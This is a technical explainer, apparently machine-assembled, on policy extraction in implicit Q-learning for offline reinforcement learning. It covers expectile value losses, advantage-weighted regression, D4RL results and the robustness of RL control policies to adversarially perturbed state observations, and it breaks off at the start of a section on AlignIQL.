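# Policy extraction in implicit Q-learning and robustness to false state observations

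## Offline reinforcement learning, implicit Q-learning and attacks on observed states

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) introduced implicit Q-learning (IQL), an algorithm for offline reinforcement learning. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns how to act from a fixed record of past experience, without trying out actions while it learns. IQL estimates how good the recorded actions were, and a separate step, policy extraction, turns those estimates into a rule for choosing actions. Several extraction methods exist, and they favour different actions given the same record. The choice of method may also affect how the agent acts when its information is wrong, for instance when a robot's sensor misreports the position of a leg.

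### States, actions and values

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in a state $s$ (for a walking robot, the positions and velocities of its joints). The agent takes an action $a$ (the torques on those joints), receives a reward $r$, and the environment moves to a next state $s'$ that depends only on $s$ and $a$. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The aim is a high return, which is the sum of all rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 once for every step of delay.

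Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial, give the standard definitions of value. $V(s)$ is the return to expect from state $s$ under a policy. $Q(s,a)$ is the return to expect if the agent first takes action $a$ and follows the policy from then on. The two depend on each other:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[Q(s,a)], \qquad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')].$$

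The advantage of an action is the difference $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. If $V$ is a policy's average $Q$, the advantages average to zero under that policy. IQL sets $V$ higher than the average for the policy that collected the data, so under that policy the average advantage is negative.

Q-learning, the classic method that IQL imitates, learns $Q$ by moving it towards the target $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. This works well enough online, but the maximum causes problems offline.

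### Why the values of unseen actions are unreliable

An offline algorithm learns only from a dataset of transitions $(s,a,r,s')$. The behaviour policy $\mu$ is the policy, or mixture of policies, that chose the actions in the dataset. The maximum in the Q-learning target runs over all actions, including ones that $\mu$ never took in states near $s'$. With no data for those actions, the network overestimates the values of some and underestimates others, and the maximum selects the overestimated ones.

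An online agent would soon try such an action, receive a lower reward than expected and revise the estimate. An offline agent can't try the action, so the overestimate remains and is used to compute the targets for earlier states, and further training builds on the error. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a 2019 experiment by Kumar and colleagues, who trained soft actor-critic, a standard online algorithm, on fixed data from a simulated running robot. The return first rose and then fell sharply as training went on. Larger datasets did not generally prevent the fall, so ordinary overfitting does not explain it.

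The same tutorial explains that unfamiliar actions cause problems during training, while unfamiliar states cause problems only once the agent acts, because training evaluates $Q$ only at states from the dataset. IQL addresses the problem of unfamiliar actions, but its value learning does not prepare the agent for states missing from the dataset. A false observation can be such a state.

### The two value losses of IQL

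One simple way to avoid unseen actions is to drop the maximum and use the action $a'$ that the dataset records next, with the target $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$. This is the SARSA target (short for state, action, reward, state, action). But minimising squared error fits $Q$ to the mean of its targets, so $Q$ becomes the value of the behaviour policy, including its mistakes. Kostrikov and colleagues demonstrate the problem in a small U-shaped maze with a reward of 10 at the goal, where a quarter of all moves end in a random place. Their dataset holds one good trajectory and 99 random ones. A method that only evaluates the behaviour policy learns values that fade out a short way from the goal, and it yields a poor policy.

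IQL still uses only recorded actions but replaces the mean with an expectile, an asymmetric average. For an error $u$, the expectile loss is

$$L_2^\tau(u) = |\tau - \mathbb{1}(u<0)|\, u^2,$$

which is $\tau u^2$ when the estimate is too low and $(1-\tau)u^2$ when it is too high. With $\tau = 0.5$ the minimiser is the ordinary mean. With $\tau = 0.9$ an underestimate costs nine times as much as an overestimate of the same size, so the best fit moves up towards the larger values.

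It would be natural to put this loss straight on the SARSA target, but then the expectile would also pick up luck. A mediocre action that once happened to land in a good state would produce one very high target, and an asymmetric average gives high targets extra weight. Kostrikov and colleagues therefore split the problem in two. First they fit $V$ to the current $Q$:

$$L_V = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L_2^\tau(Q(s,a) - V(s))\big].$$

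At a given state, only the choice of action varies here, so the optimism applies to actions alone. Then they fit $Q$ by plain squared error:

$$L_Q = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[(r(s,a) + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a))^2\big].$$

Squared error averages over the possible next states, both lucky and unlucky. Training alternates between the two losses. The first loss uses $Q$ from a slowly updated copy of the network, taking the smaller of two such estimates to further guard against overestimation.

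Neither loss needs an action from outside the data. $Q$ is evaluated only at recorded pairs $(s,a)$, and its target uses $V(s')$, which depends only on the recorded next state $s'$. The values can still exceed those of the behaviour policy, because $V$ gives more weight to the better recorded actions and each update carries the resulting higher values one step further back. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that $V$ never falls as $\tau$ rises, and that as $\tau$ approaches 1 it approaches the largest $Q$ among actions that $\mu$ takes with positive probability. That limit is Q-learning restricted to the data, which is why the method is called "implicit".

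In practice, practitioners avoid values of $\tau$ as high as 0.999 because the optimisation gets harder as the asymmetry grows. The original experiments used 0.7 for simulated running and 0.9 for maze navigation. The phrase "the recorded actions in a state" is also somewhat idealised. When states are continuous, a dataset almost never contains the same state twice, so the expectile depends on the network's ability to pool data from nearby states.

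### Four actions in one state

A single state with four actions makes the numbers concrete. Suppose that $\mu$ takes each action a quarter of the time, that the four $Q$ values are 0, 1, 2 and 4, and that $\tau = 0.9$. The mean is $7/4 = 1.75$. For the expectile, set the derivative of the loss to zero: the weighted pull from actions above $V$ must balance the weighted pull from those below. If $V$ lies between 2 and 4, only the best action is above it, and

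$$0.9\,(4 - V) = 0.1\,\big[(V-0) + (V-1) + (V-2)\big].$$

The equal probabilities cancel, which gives $3.6 - 0.9V = 0.3V - 0.3$, so $V = 3.9/1.2 = 3.25$, which does lie between 2 and 4. The same calculation gives about 2.31 with $\tau = 0.7$ and about 3.91, close to the maximum of 4, with $\tau = 0.99$.

The advantages at $V = 3.25$ are $-3.25$, $-2.25$, $-1.25$ and $+0.75$, so only the best action has a positive advantage. If $V were the plain mean instead of the expectile, the action with $Q = 2$ would also have a slightly positive advantage.

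Expectiles also depend on how low the values of bad actions are. *UNIQ* (2026), a method that trains groups of value networks at $\tau$ = 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, contrasts them with quantiles, which depend on the order of values. If the worst action's value in the example falls from 0 to $-8$, $V$ drops from 3.25 to about 2.58, although the best action is still worth 4 and the 0.9-quantile is unchanged. An error in one poor action's estimated value can therefore shift the advantages of all the others.

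### Why the policy needs a step of its own

The obvious rule for extracting a policy is to take the action with the highest $Q$. This can be reasonable when there are few actions, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does it in a pricing problem with ten possible prices. When the actions are joint torques, the search runs over a continuous space that is mostly absent from the data, so policy extraction reintroduces the overestimated actions that IQL kept out of training.

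Kostrikov and colleagues instead fit a policy network to the recorded actions, weighting each action exponentially by its advantage, a technique called advantage-weighted regression. The weights are used only during training, and the trained network selects actions without $Q$ or $V$. *IDQL* (Hansen-Estruch, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2023) moved the weighting to decision time. Each time the agent acts, it samples candidate actions from a model of the behaviour policy and uses the learned values to choose among them.

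They also asked which policy the learned $V$ belongs to. In the example, 3.25 is the ordinary mean of $Q$ under a policy that takes the best action nine times as often as each of the others. IQL never constructs this policy explicitly during training. In *AlignIQL*, He, Shen and colleagues (2024) explicitly required the policy's average $Q$ in each state to equal $V$. They call this condition policy alignment, but policy-value consistency is a less ambiguous name because the condition has nothing to do with human values. One of their solutions weights actions by the squared advantage. Consistency is a different goal from the highest return. In the example, always taking the best action gives an average $Q$ of 4 rather than 3.25, which violates the condition.

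The extracted policy does not affect $Q$ or $V$. A researcher can therefore train the values once, extract policies from them with different methods, and attribute any difference in behaviour to the extraction method.

Later algorithms still use or adapt IQL's value losses. *GEM* (2026) fits its $V$ with the same expectile loss. *Learning While Deploying* (2026), a system for training fleets of robots, keeps IQL's optimistic targets but replaces the single expectile with a model of the whole distribution of values.

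### The D4RL benchmark

Most experiments with these methods use D4RL (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a collection of datasets and simulated tasks. In its locomotion tasks, three simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d) must move forward. The data come from policies at various stages of training. A "medium" dataset contains data from a half-trained policy, "medium-replay" contains everything in the training buffer up to that point, and "medium-expert" contains equal amounts of expert and weaker data.

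AntMaze puts a four-legged robot in a maze and rewards it only for reaching the goal. Few if any of the recorded trajectories in the larger mazes solve the task, so an algorithm has to join parts of different trajectories, which researchers call stitching. Adroit is a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom that hammers a nail, opens a door, twirls a pen or moves a ball. Some Adroit datasets contain only 25 human demonstrations per task.

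The normalised score puts all of this on one scale:

$$100 \times \frac{\text{score} - \text{random score}}{\text{expert score} - \text{random score}}.$$

A score of 0 corresponds to a policy that acts at random, and 100 to a reference expert. For AntMaze, 100 is an estimate of the highest possible score, and papers commonly report the success rate. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) points out that the locomotion experts are not strictly optimal, which is why scores above 100 occur there. The same paper describes the locomotion suite as the most widely used benchmark in the field.

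The locomotion and AntMaze tasks test different things. Over nine locomotion datasets, Kostrikov and colleagues report a total score of 692.4 for IQL and 684.6 for a method that evaluates the behaviour policy and improves on it once. Over six AntMaze datasets, the totals are 378.0 for IQL and 125.3 for the other method. Locomotion data contain many near-optimal stretches, so a method can score well there without much stitching.

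### When the observed state is false

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave the standard formal model, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. It adds an adversary $\nu$ that changes what the agent observes. When the true state is $s$, the agent observes $\hat{s} = \nu(s)$ and draws its action from $\pi(\cdot|\hat{s})$. The environment still transitions from $s$, which the adversary does not change. In the paper's example, a GPS error leaves a car's true position unchanged but makes the car steer into a wall.

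The adversary must choose the false state $\hat{s}$ from a set $B(s)$ around the true state $s$. In most experiments this set contains every $\hat{s}$ with $\|\hat{s}-s\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, so each coordinate may shift by at most $\epsilon$. The coordinates are normalised first, which puts angles and velocities on a comparable scale. Typical values of $\epsilon$ for simulated robots range from 0.05 to 0.15.

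An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal deterministic policy, but this model may not. Zhang and colleagues construct a case in which some stochastic policy beats every deterministic one under attack, and in which no single policy is best in all states. They also bound the return lost to the attack by how far the policy's action probabilities can change within $B(s)$.

Neural networks are only partly responsible for policies' vulnerability to false state observations. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) computed an exact optimal policy for a small grid without a neural network, then let an adversary shift the observed position by one square. The agent repeatedly walked into a trap and never reached its target.

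Four kinds of perturbation are common in experiments. One is random noise, which draws $\hat{s}$ uniformly from the allowed set. Another is the maximal-action-difference attack, which searches the set for the $\hat{s}$ that changes the policy's action distribution most. This attack needs access to the policy but no value function, and it does not check whether the changed action is worse.

The lowest-$Q$ attack, or critic attack, does take that into account by searching for the $\hat{s}$ that minimises $Q(s,\pi(\hat{s}))$, the value *in the true state* of the action the agent takes when it observes $\hat{s}$. If $Q$ is poor, the search goes in the wrong direction and the agent looks more robust than it is. For this reason Zhang and colleagues also proposed Robust Sarsa, which trains a new $Q$ for the finished policy, with a penalty against abrupt changes, and uses it for the attack. *Certifying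 Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) describes a similar attack that raises the probability of the worst available action.

A learned adversary plans its perturbations ahead. For a fixed policy, choosing perturbations is a Markov decision process in which the adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can train the adversary. Training requires many runs against the policy but no access to the policy's internals. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues compared this attack with the others on agents they had trained with PPO, a common online algorithm. The figures are mean returns over 50 episodes, in raw reward rather than on the D4RL scale.

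| Task | $\epsilon$ | No attack | Random noise | Critic attack | Largest action change | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3167 | 2101 | 1464 | 1410 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4472 | 3007 | 3424 | 2869 | 1336 | 1086 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7117 | 5486 | 5761 | 1836 | 489 | −660 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5687 | 5261 | 4934 | 1759 | 268 | −872 |

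On Ant, random noise reduces the agent's return by less than a tenth, while the learned adversary at the same $\epsilon$ makes the robot run backwards. An agent that withstands noise may therefore have almost no protection against a deliberate attack. The critic attack does little better than noise on three of the four tasks, probably because it needs $Q$, and PPO learns $V$ but not $Q$. IQL does learn a $Q$ that the attack can use, but the offline data limit how accurate that $Q$ is.

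All of these attacks target a trained agent. Data corruption, whether deliberate or accidental, alters the states, actions or rewards in the dataset before training, and IQL then learns wrong values from it. A corrupted $s'$, for example, puts the wrong $V(s')$ into the target for $Q$, and the error persists even if every later observation is correct. Under a state perturbation, $Q$ and $V$ may be accurate, but the agent chooses its action for the wrong state. A defence against one need not help against the other. Perturbed actions, where the robot executes a different action from the one the policy chose, are a third problem. According to *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025), they have received less attention than perturbed states in offline research on robustness.

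## Theory: weighting actions by the exponential of their advantage

IQL's extraction step imitates the recorded actions, weighting each by $\exp(\beta A)$, where $A$ is the action's advantage. The exponential comes from solving for the best policy within a set distance of the behaviour policy $\mu$.

### The best policy within a limited distance of the data

The distance here is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

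$$D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\mu(a|s)}.$$

It is zero when the two policies agree, and infinite when $\pi$ takes an action that $\mu$ never takes.

Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, start from the improvement of a new policy over the one that collected the data. Write $J$ for a policy's expected return. The improvement equals the advantage that $\pi$ collects over the states it visits:

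$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A^\mu(s,a)\big],$$

where $d_\pi$ is the discounted count of visits to each state and $A^\mu$ is the advantage under $\mu$'s own values. To see why, note that each advantage is on average $r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$. Along a trajectory the $V$ terms cancel in pairs, which leaves the return minus the value of the first state.

An offline agent cannot observe $d_\pi$, so Peng and colleagues use the states in the dataset instead. This substitution is accurate only while $\pi$ stays close to $\mu$, which is one reason for limiting the distance between them. The other reason is that $Q$ is unreliable for actions far from the data.

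In a single state, the problem is now to maximise $\sum_a \pi(a)A(a)$ subject to $D_{KL}(\pi\|\mu)\le\epsilon$ and $\sum_a\pi(a)=1$. Attach a multiplier $\lambda$ to the first condition and $\kappa$ to the second, differentiate with respect to $\pi(a)$ and set the result to zero:

$$A(a) - \lambda\big[\log\pi(a) - \log\mu(a) + 1\big] - \kappa = 0.$$

Solving for $\pi(a)$ gives $\mu(a)\exp(A(a)/\lambda)$ times a constant. With $\beta = 1/\lambda$ this is

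$$\pi^*(a|s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\mu(a|s)\,\exp\big(\beta A(s,a)\big), \qquad Z(s) = \sum_a \mu(a|s)\exp\big(\beta A(s,a)\big).$$

A tight limit means a large $\lambda$ and so a small $\beta$. (This text follows IQL's convention, so $\beta$ here is the reciprocal of Peng and colleagues' $\beta$.) In principle one would choose $\epsilon$ and solve for $\beta$, but Peng and colleagues found that a constant $\beta$ works. The policy then moves further from $\mu$ in states where the actions differ more in value.

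IQL uses its own $Q$ and $V$ instead of $\mu$'s. The algebra is the same for any function of the action, although the sum is then no longer strictly an improvement over $\mu$. $V$ also cancels out of $\pi^*$, because it multiplies every weight in a state by the same factor, $\exp(-\beta V(s))$, and dividing by $Z(s)$ removes that factor.

### Fitting a network to the weighted data

The formula for $\pi^*$ contains $\mu$, which nobody knows. The remedy is to fit a policy network $\pi_\phi$ by minimising $D_{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_\phi)$. Only one part of that divergence depends on the network:

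$$-\sum_a \pi^*(a|s)\log\pi_\phi(a|s) = -\frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\big[\exp(\beta A(s,a))\log\pi_\phi(a|s)\big].$$

The right-hand side is an average over actions from $\mu$, and the dataset is a sample of exactly those. Leaving out $1/Z(s)$ gives the objective of advantage-weighted regression (AWR):

$$\max_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\exp(\beta A(s,a))\log\pi_\phi(a|s)\big].$$

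This is ordinary imitation learning with a weight on each example. Nair, Gupta and colleagues (2020) point out in *AWAC* that reversing the order of the policies in the divergence, and so minimising $D_{KL}(\pi_\phi\|\pi^*)$, would require the probability that $\mu$ gives to each action, and hence a separate model of $\mu$. They wanted to continue training robots online after the offline phase, and found that such models fit the data worse as new experience came in.

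Dropping $Z(s)$ would be harmless if the network could fit every state separately, but a real network shares parameters across states, so states with a large $Z(s)$ get more weight. *PIQL* (Han, Afifi and Marot, 2026) explains that practitioners usually omit $Z(s)$ anyway because errors in estimating it do more harm than the correction does good.

Subtracting $V$ keeps the weights on a similar scale across states. Without it, the weight would be $\exp(\beta Q)$, and at $\beta=1$ a state whose actions are all worth about 20 would outweigh one whose actions are worth about 10 by a factor of 22,000. When Peng and colleagues removed the baseline $V$ from their algorithm, performance fell noticeably.

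### From relative entropy policy search to IQL

Weighting actions exponentially is older than deep reinforcement learning. Reward-weighted regression (Peters and Schaal, 2007) weighted actions by the exponential of their return, with no baseline. Relative entropy policy search (Peters, Mülling and Altün, 2010) derived similar weights from a limit on KL divergence. According to Peng and colleagues, these later weights contain a term that resembles an advantage, but computing it requires minimising a complicated dual function with a linear value function.

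AWR replaced that with two regressions, one that fits $V$ to observed returns and one that fits the policy. It also reused data from earlier policies. In online training on the simulated Walker2d robot, it reached a final return of 5813, compared with 406 for reward-weighted regression. When trained only on a fixed dataset, it matched or beat the policy that had collected the data.

AWAC (advantage weighted actor critic) uses the same policy step as AWR, but it learns $Q$ for the current policy instead of estimating the value of the policies that collected the data. Its targets use the current policy's next action, which may be missing from the data. IQL also keeps the policy step, but it learns values with expectile losses, which don't require a policy. In Kostrikov and colleagues' comparison, AWAC scored a total of 107.7 on the six AntMaze datasets, while IQL scored 378.0. Both methods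 use exponential weights, so most of that gap probably comes from how they learn values.

### What beta does, and why implementations clip the weights

At $\beta = 0$ every weight is 1 and the policy imitates $\mu$. As $\beta$ grows, the action with the highest $Q$ takes all the probability. In the four-action state from the previous section ($Q$ = 0, 1, 2 and 4, each action equally common, $V = 3.25$ at $\tau = 0.9$) the policy $\pi^*$ looks like this:

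| $\beta$ | $Q=0$ | $Q=1$ | $Q=2$ | $Q=4$ | Mean $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 1.75 |
| 0.5 | 7.8% | 12.9% | 21.3% | 57.9% | 2.87 |
| 1 | 1.5% | 4.1% | 11.2% | 83.1% | 3.59 |
| 3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 99.7% | 3.99 |

The effect of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. Kostrikov and colleagues rescaled the locomotion rewards by the difference in return between the best and worst trajectories in each dataset, and used $\beta = 3$. They used $\beta = 10$ for AntMaze and $\beta = 0.5$ for the Adroit hand and a set of kitchen tasks.

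The exponential weight grows quickly with the advantage. At $\beta = 10$, an advantage of 0.75 gives a weight of about 1,800, and an overestimated $Q$ can produce a far larger one. A single such example then dominates the gradient of its batch. Peng and colleagues therefore cap the weights, and Kostrikov and colleagues set the cap at 100.

The cap gives the same weight to every action whose advantage is at least $\ln(100)/\beta$. This threshold is about 1.5 for the locomotion tasks but only 0.46 for AntMaze. The AntMaze training reward is −1 per step until the robot reaches the goal, so the threshold is less than the penalty for one step. Two AntMaze actions with advantages of 0.6 and 0.9 would get weights in the ratio 1 to 20 without the cap, but with it they get the same weight. The clipped policy still avoids bad actions but no longer separates good actions from very good ones, so it is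 less selective than the reported $\beta$ suggests.

### The policy that IQL's values describe

Hansen-Estruch and colleagues object that IQL learns the value of a different policy from the exponential one it extracts. The KL constraint is imposed only at extraction and has no counterpart in the two value losses.

Their theory covers any convex loss $U$ with its minimum at zero. Suppose that $V$ minimises $\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}[U(Q-V)]$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

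$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\big[U'(Q - V)\big] = 0.$$

Because $U$ is convex with its minimum at zero, $U'(Q-V)$ has the same sign as $Q-V$. It therefore equals $Q - V$ times a weight that is never negative:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\big[w\,(Q-V)\big] = 0, \qquad w(s,a) = \frac{|U'(Q-V)|}{|Q-V|}.$$

Rearranging gives $V = \mathbb{E}_\mu[wQ]/\mathbb{E}_\mu[w]$, so $V$ is the ordinary average of $Q$ under the policy proportional to $\mu w$. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues call this policy the implicit policy.

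For the expectile loss, $U'(u)$ is $2\tau u$ above zero and $2(1-\tau)u$ below. The weight is thus $\tau$ for actions better than $V$ and $1-\tau$ for the rest, up to a factor of 2 that cancels. In the example, the weights are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, which give probabilities of 8.3, 8.3, 8.3 and 75 percent. The mean $Q$ is then exactly 3.25, compared with 3.59 for exponential weights with $\beta = 1$.

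Expectile weights take only two values, so they change the behaviour policy little. At $\tau = 0.9$, they raise the probability of one action relative to another by at most a factor of nine. If 1 percent of the recorded actions in a state are good and the rest are equally bad, the implicit policy takes a good one only 8.3 percent of the time. Exponential weights have no such limit until they are clipped.

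Other losses imply other policies. The quantile loss gives $|\tau - \mathbb{1}(Q<V)|/|Q-V|$, which concentrates on actions whose $Q$ is close to $V$. The linex loss, $\exp(\beta u) - \beta u$, leads to

$$V(s) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\big[\exp(\beta Q(s,a))\big],$$

and with this $V$ the normaliser $Z(s)$ is exactly 1. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues call it the correct critic for AWR. That holds in a particular sense. In the example, with $\beta = 1$, this $V$ is 2.80, while the exponential policy's mean $Q$ is 3.59. The difference of 0.79 is the policy's KL divergence from $\mu$, so linex values charge the policy for its departure from the data. The policy whose plain average is 2.80 has the weight $|\exp(\beta u)-1|/|u|$ with $u = Q - V$, and takes the best action only 57 percent of the time.

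If $Q$ is exact and a policy's average $Q$ is at least $V$ in every state, then its true return is also at least $V$ in every state. In the example, the exponential policy with $\beta = 1$ meets that condition, so the mismatch is in its favour. With $\beta = 0.5$ the average is 2.87, which is below the $V$ of 3.25, so the guarantee no longer holds. A $\beta$ of about 0.71 would make the average equal $V$, but a state with differences in $Q$ twice as large would need half that $\beta$ to match its own $V$, so no single $\beta$ makes the two equal in every state.

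He et al. note that the implicit policy holds only for the optimal value function, and only under certain losses. Suppose that in the four-action state the network has learned $V = 3$ instead of 3.25. The same single action lies above $V$, so the weights are unchanged and the policy's average is still 3.25, which no longer equals the learned $V$.

Hansen-Estruch and colleagues also departed from the implicit policy in practice. They got better results by always taking the best candidate action, and they suggest this is most likely because the implicit policy gives some probability to poor actions.

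### Training-time and decision-time weighting

IQL applies its weights while training a network that outputs a Gaussian distribution, whose mean depends on the state but whose spread does not. The Gaussian mean that optimizes the AWR objective is the weighted average of the recorded actions. Suppose the action worth 4 is a torque of +1 and the other three are torques of −1. The mean is then 0.66 with exponential weights ($\beta=1$) and 0.5 with expectile weights. Neither torque is in the data, and $Q$ may be low at both.

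Hansen-Estruch and colleagues show this in a one-step problem with three clusters of good and bad actions in a plane. The fitted Gaussian did not match the implicit policy at any $\beta$ they tried. Using a more flexible network to fix this creates a different problem, because highly expressive models can raise the likelihood of all their training examples regardless of the weights. When the same group trained a diffusion model with AWR weights, performance did not improve.

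They moved the weighting to decision time instead. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from recorded actions that its developers have deliberately corrupted. To produce a new action, it starts from pure noise and cleans it in small steps. Trained without weights, such a model $\mu_\phi$ imitates the behaviour policy, including any separate clusters of actions. At each step the agent then

1. observes $s$ and samples $N$ candidate actions from $\mu_\phi(\cdot|s)$;
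2. computes a weight $w(s,a_i)$ for each candidate from $Q$ and $V$;
3. divides the weights by their sum and draws one candidate with those probabilities.

With $N=1$ this is imitation, and as $N$ grows the distribution of the chosen action approaches one proportional to $\mu_\phi w$. Changing the weight requires no retraining. However, $Q$ and sometimes $V$ must be evaluated on whatever state the agent observes, whereas a policy fitted at training time can be used without them.

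The greedy version replaces the draw in step 3 with the candidate of highest weight. For exponential weights this makes $\beta$ irrelevant. All candidates belong to the same state, so they share one $V(s)$, and for any $\beta > 0$

$$\exp\big(\beta(Q_i - V)\big) > \exp\big(\beta(Q_j - V)\big) \iff Q_i > Q_j.$$

When the agent greedily picks the candidate with the largest exponential weight, it always takes the one with the highest $Q$, whatever $\beta$ and $V$ are. An experiment with this setup therefore tests $Q$ and the behaviour model, but not $\beta$. With expectile weights, all candidates above $V$ would tie.

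Only $N$ remains to control the policy. In the example, if $Q$ is right, the best of four candidates has an average $Q$ of 3.30, and the best of sixteen has 3.98. But a larger $N$ also makes it more likely that some candidate lies outside the data and has an overestimated $Q$, and greedy choice will pick it. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues saw this with a simple network as the diffusion model, where raising $N$ lowered the scores, especially in AntMaze. A network with residual connections and layer normalisation produced fewer outliers and largely removed the problem.

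### Sparse weights

An exponential is never zero, so AWR always imitates bad actions a little. Sparse Q-learning (SQL), which Xu and colleagues published in 2023, gives some actions a weight of exactly zero. The difference comes from the measure of distance. Write $x = \pi/\mu$ and replace the KL limit with a penalty of $\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[x^2 - x]$, the chi-squared divergence times $\alpha$. Setting the derivative to zero makes $x$ a linear function of $Q$, and because probabilities cannot be negative, the line stops at zero:

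$$\frac{\pi^*(a|s)}{\mu(a|s)} = \max\Big(0,\; \frac{Q(s,a) - c(s)}{2\alpha}\Big).$$

The constant $c(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$ in the four-action state, $c = 1$, the probabilities are 0, 0, 25 and 75 percent, and the mean $Q$ is 3.5. The best action is as likely as under the expectile weights, but the rest of the probability goes to the second-best action instead of being spread over the other three. When $Q$ is overestimated, linear weights grow far more slowly than exponential ones.

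Finding $c(s)$ in every state is awkward, and SQL avoids it with an approximation that Han et al. consider restrictive. According to He et al., the same framework explains why a large $\tau$ can make IQL worse in practice.

### Changes proposed in 2025 and 2026

The KL limit caps what exponential weighting can achieve. Han and colleagues give the bound

$$J(\pi) \le J(\mu) + \frac{V_{\max}}{\sqrt{2}\,(1-\gamma)}\sqrt{\epsilon},$$

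where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value. If $\mu$ is poor and $\epsilon$ is small, the new policy is poor too, even when the dataset contains some excellent actions. Their method, PIQL, therefore uses a support constraint, which only forbids actions that $\mu$ never takes. It multiplies each weight by the ratio of the current policy to the behaviour policy:

$$\frac{\pi_\phi(a|s)}{\mu(a|s)}\,\exp\big(\beta A(s,a)\big).$$

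The ratio weights the recorded actions as if they came from the current policy, so each round of training starts from the previous round's result. If the advantages stayed fixed, two rounds at $\beta = 1$ would give the same policy as one round at $\beta = 2$, and the probability of the best action in the example would rise from 83 to 98 percent. Computing the ratio requires an estimate of $\mu$, which AWAC did not need.

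PIQL totalled 738.9 on the nine locomotion datasets, compared with 692.4 for IQL, and 500.0 on AntMaze, compared with 378.0 for IQL. PIQL also replaces the fixed $\tau$ with one that adapts during training, so these totals don't isolate the effect of the weight.

AWR is also limited to imitating recorded actions. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2025) first adds to each recorded action $a$ a small shift $\delta$ that raises $Q$, and then fits the policy to $a + \delta$ with the weight $\exp(\beta(Q(s,a+\delta) - V(s)))$. The maximum shift is proportional to $\exp(-\alpha A)$, so worse actions can move farther. With $\alpha = 1$ in the example, the worst action can move about 55 times as far as the best.

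This gives up IQL's rule of never evaluating $Q$ away from the data, in exchange for a bound on how far away the evaluation goes. The bound has to be reasonably tight: when Mao and colleagues loosened it too much, the values diverged in some runs. With a well-chosen bound the method totalled 441.6 on AntMaze, where their IQL baseline had 392.4. (They used a newer version of the datasets than Han and colleagues, so the two sets of totals are not comparable.)

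In *Diffusion Self-Weighted Guidance for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Tagle, Ruiz-del-Solar and Tobar (2025) still use the weights at decision time, but without the $N$ candidates. They compute the weight of every recorded action, append it to the action as an extra coordinate, and train a single diffusion model on the pairs. As the model denoises a new sample, it also predicts the sample's final weight, and the gradient of the logarithm of that prediction steers the sample towards actions with high weights. Earlier guidance methods needed a second network for this.

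Expectile weights take only two values and so provide little gradient. Tagle and colleagues therefore smooth them into $(1-\tau) + (2\tau - 1)\,\sigma(A)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises gradually from 0 to 1. After smoothing, the mean $Q$ under the weighted policy no longer equals $V$. In the example, the policy with smoothed weights takes the best action 52 percent of the time, and its mean $Q$ is 2.69 instead of 3.25.

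They also compared three weights within their method on the locomotion datasets. The smoothed expectile weight averaged 75.5, the exponential weight 69.9 and the linex weight 63.6, and they suspect that the exponentials made training unstable. Exponentials would be especially harmful in this method, because the diffusion model has to predict the weight itself and a few very large values would distort its training. The ranking is therefore weak evidence against exponential weights in AWR, where they only scale the loss and a cap limits them.

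## Theory: weighting actions by their squared advantage

Hansen-Estruch and colleagues had found a mismatch between IQL's values and its extracted policy. The first version of *AlignIQL*, published by He and colleagues in May 2024, addresses this mismatch by taking the learned $Q$ and $V$ as given and working out which weights produce a policy consistent with them. They have since revised the paper, but the theorems and proofs discussed here are from the first version.

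### The implicit policy-finding problem

He and colleagues call a policy $\pi$ "implied" by $Q$ and $V$ when two equations hold:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}[Q(s',a')], \qquad \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] = V(s).$$

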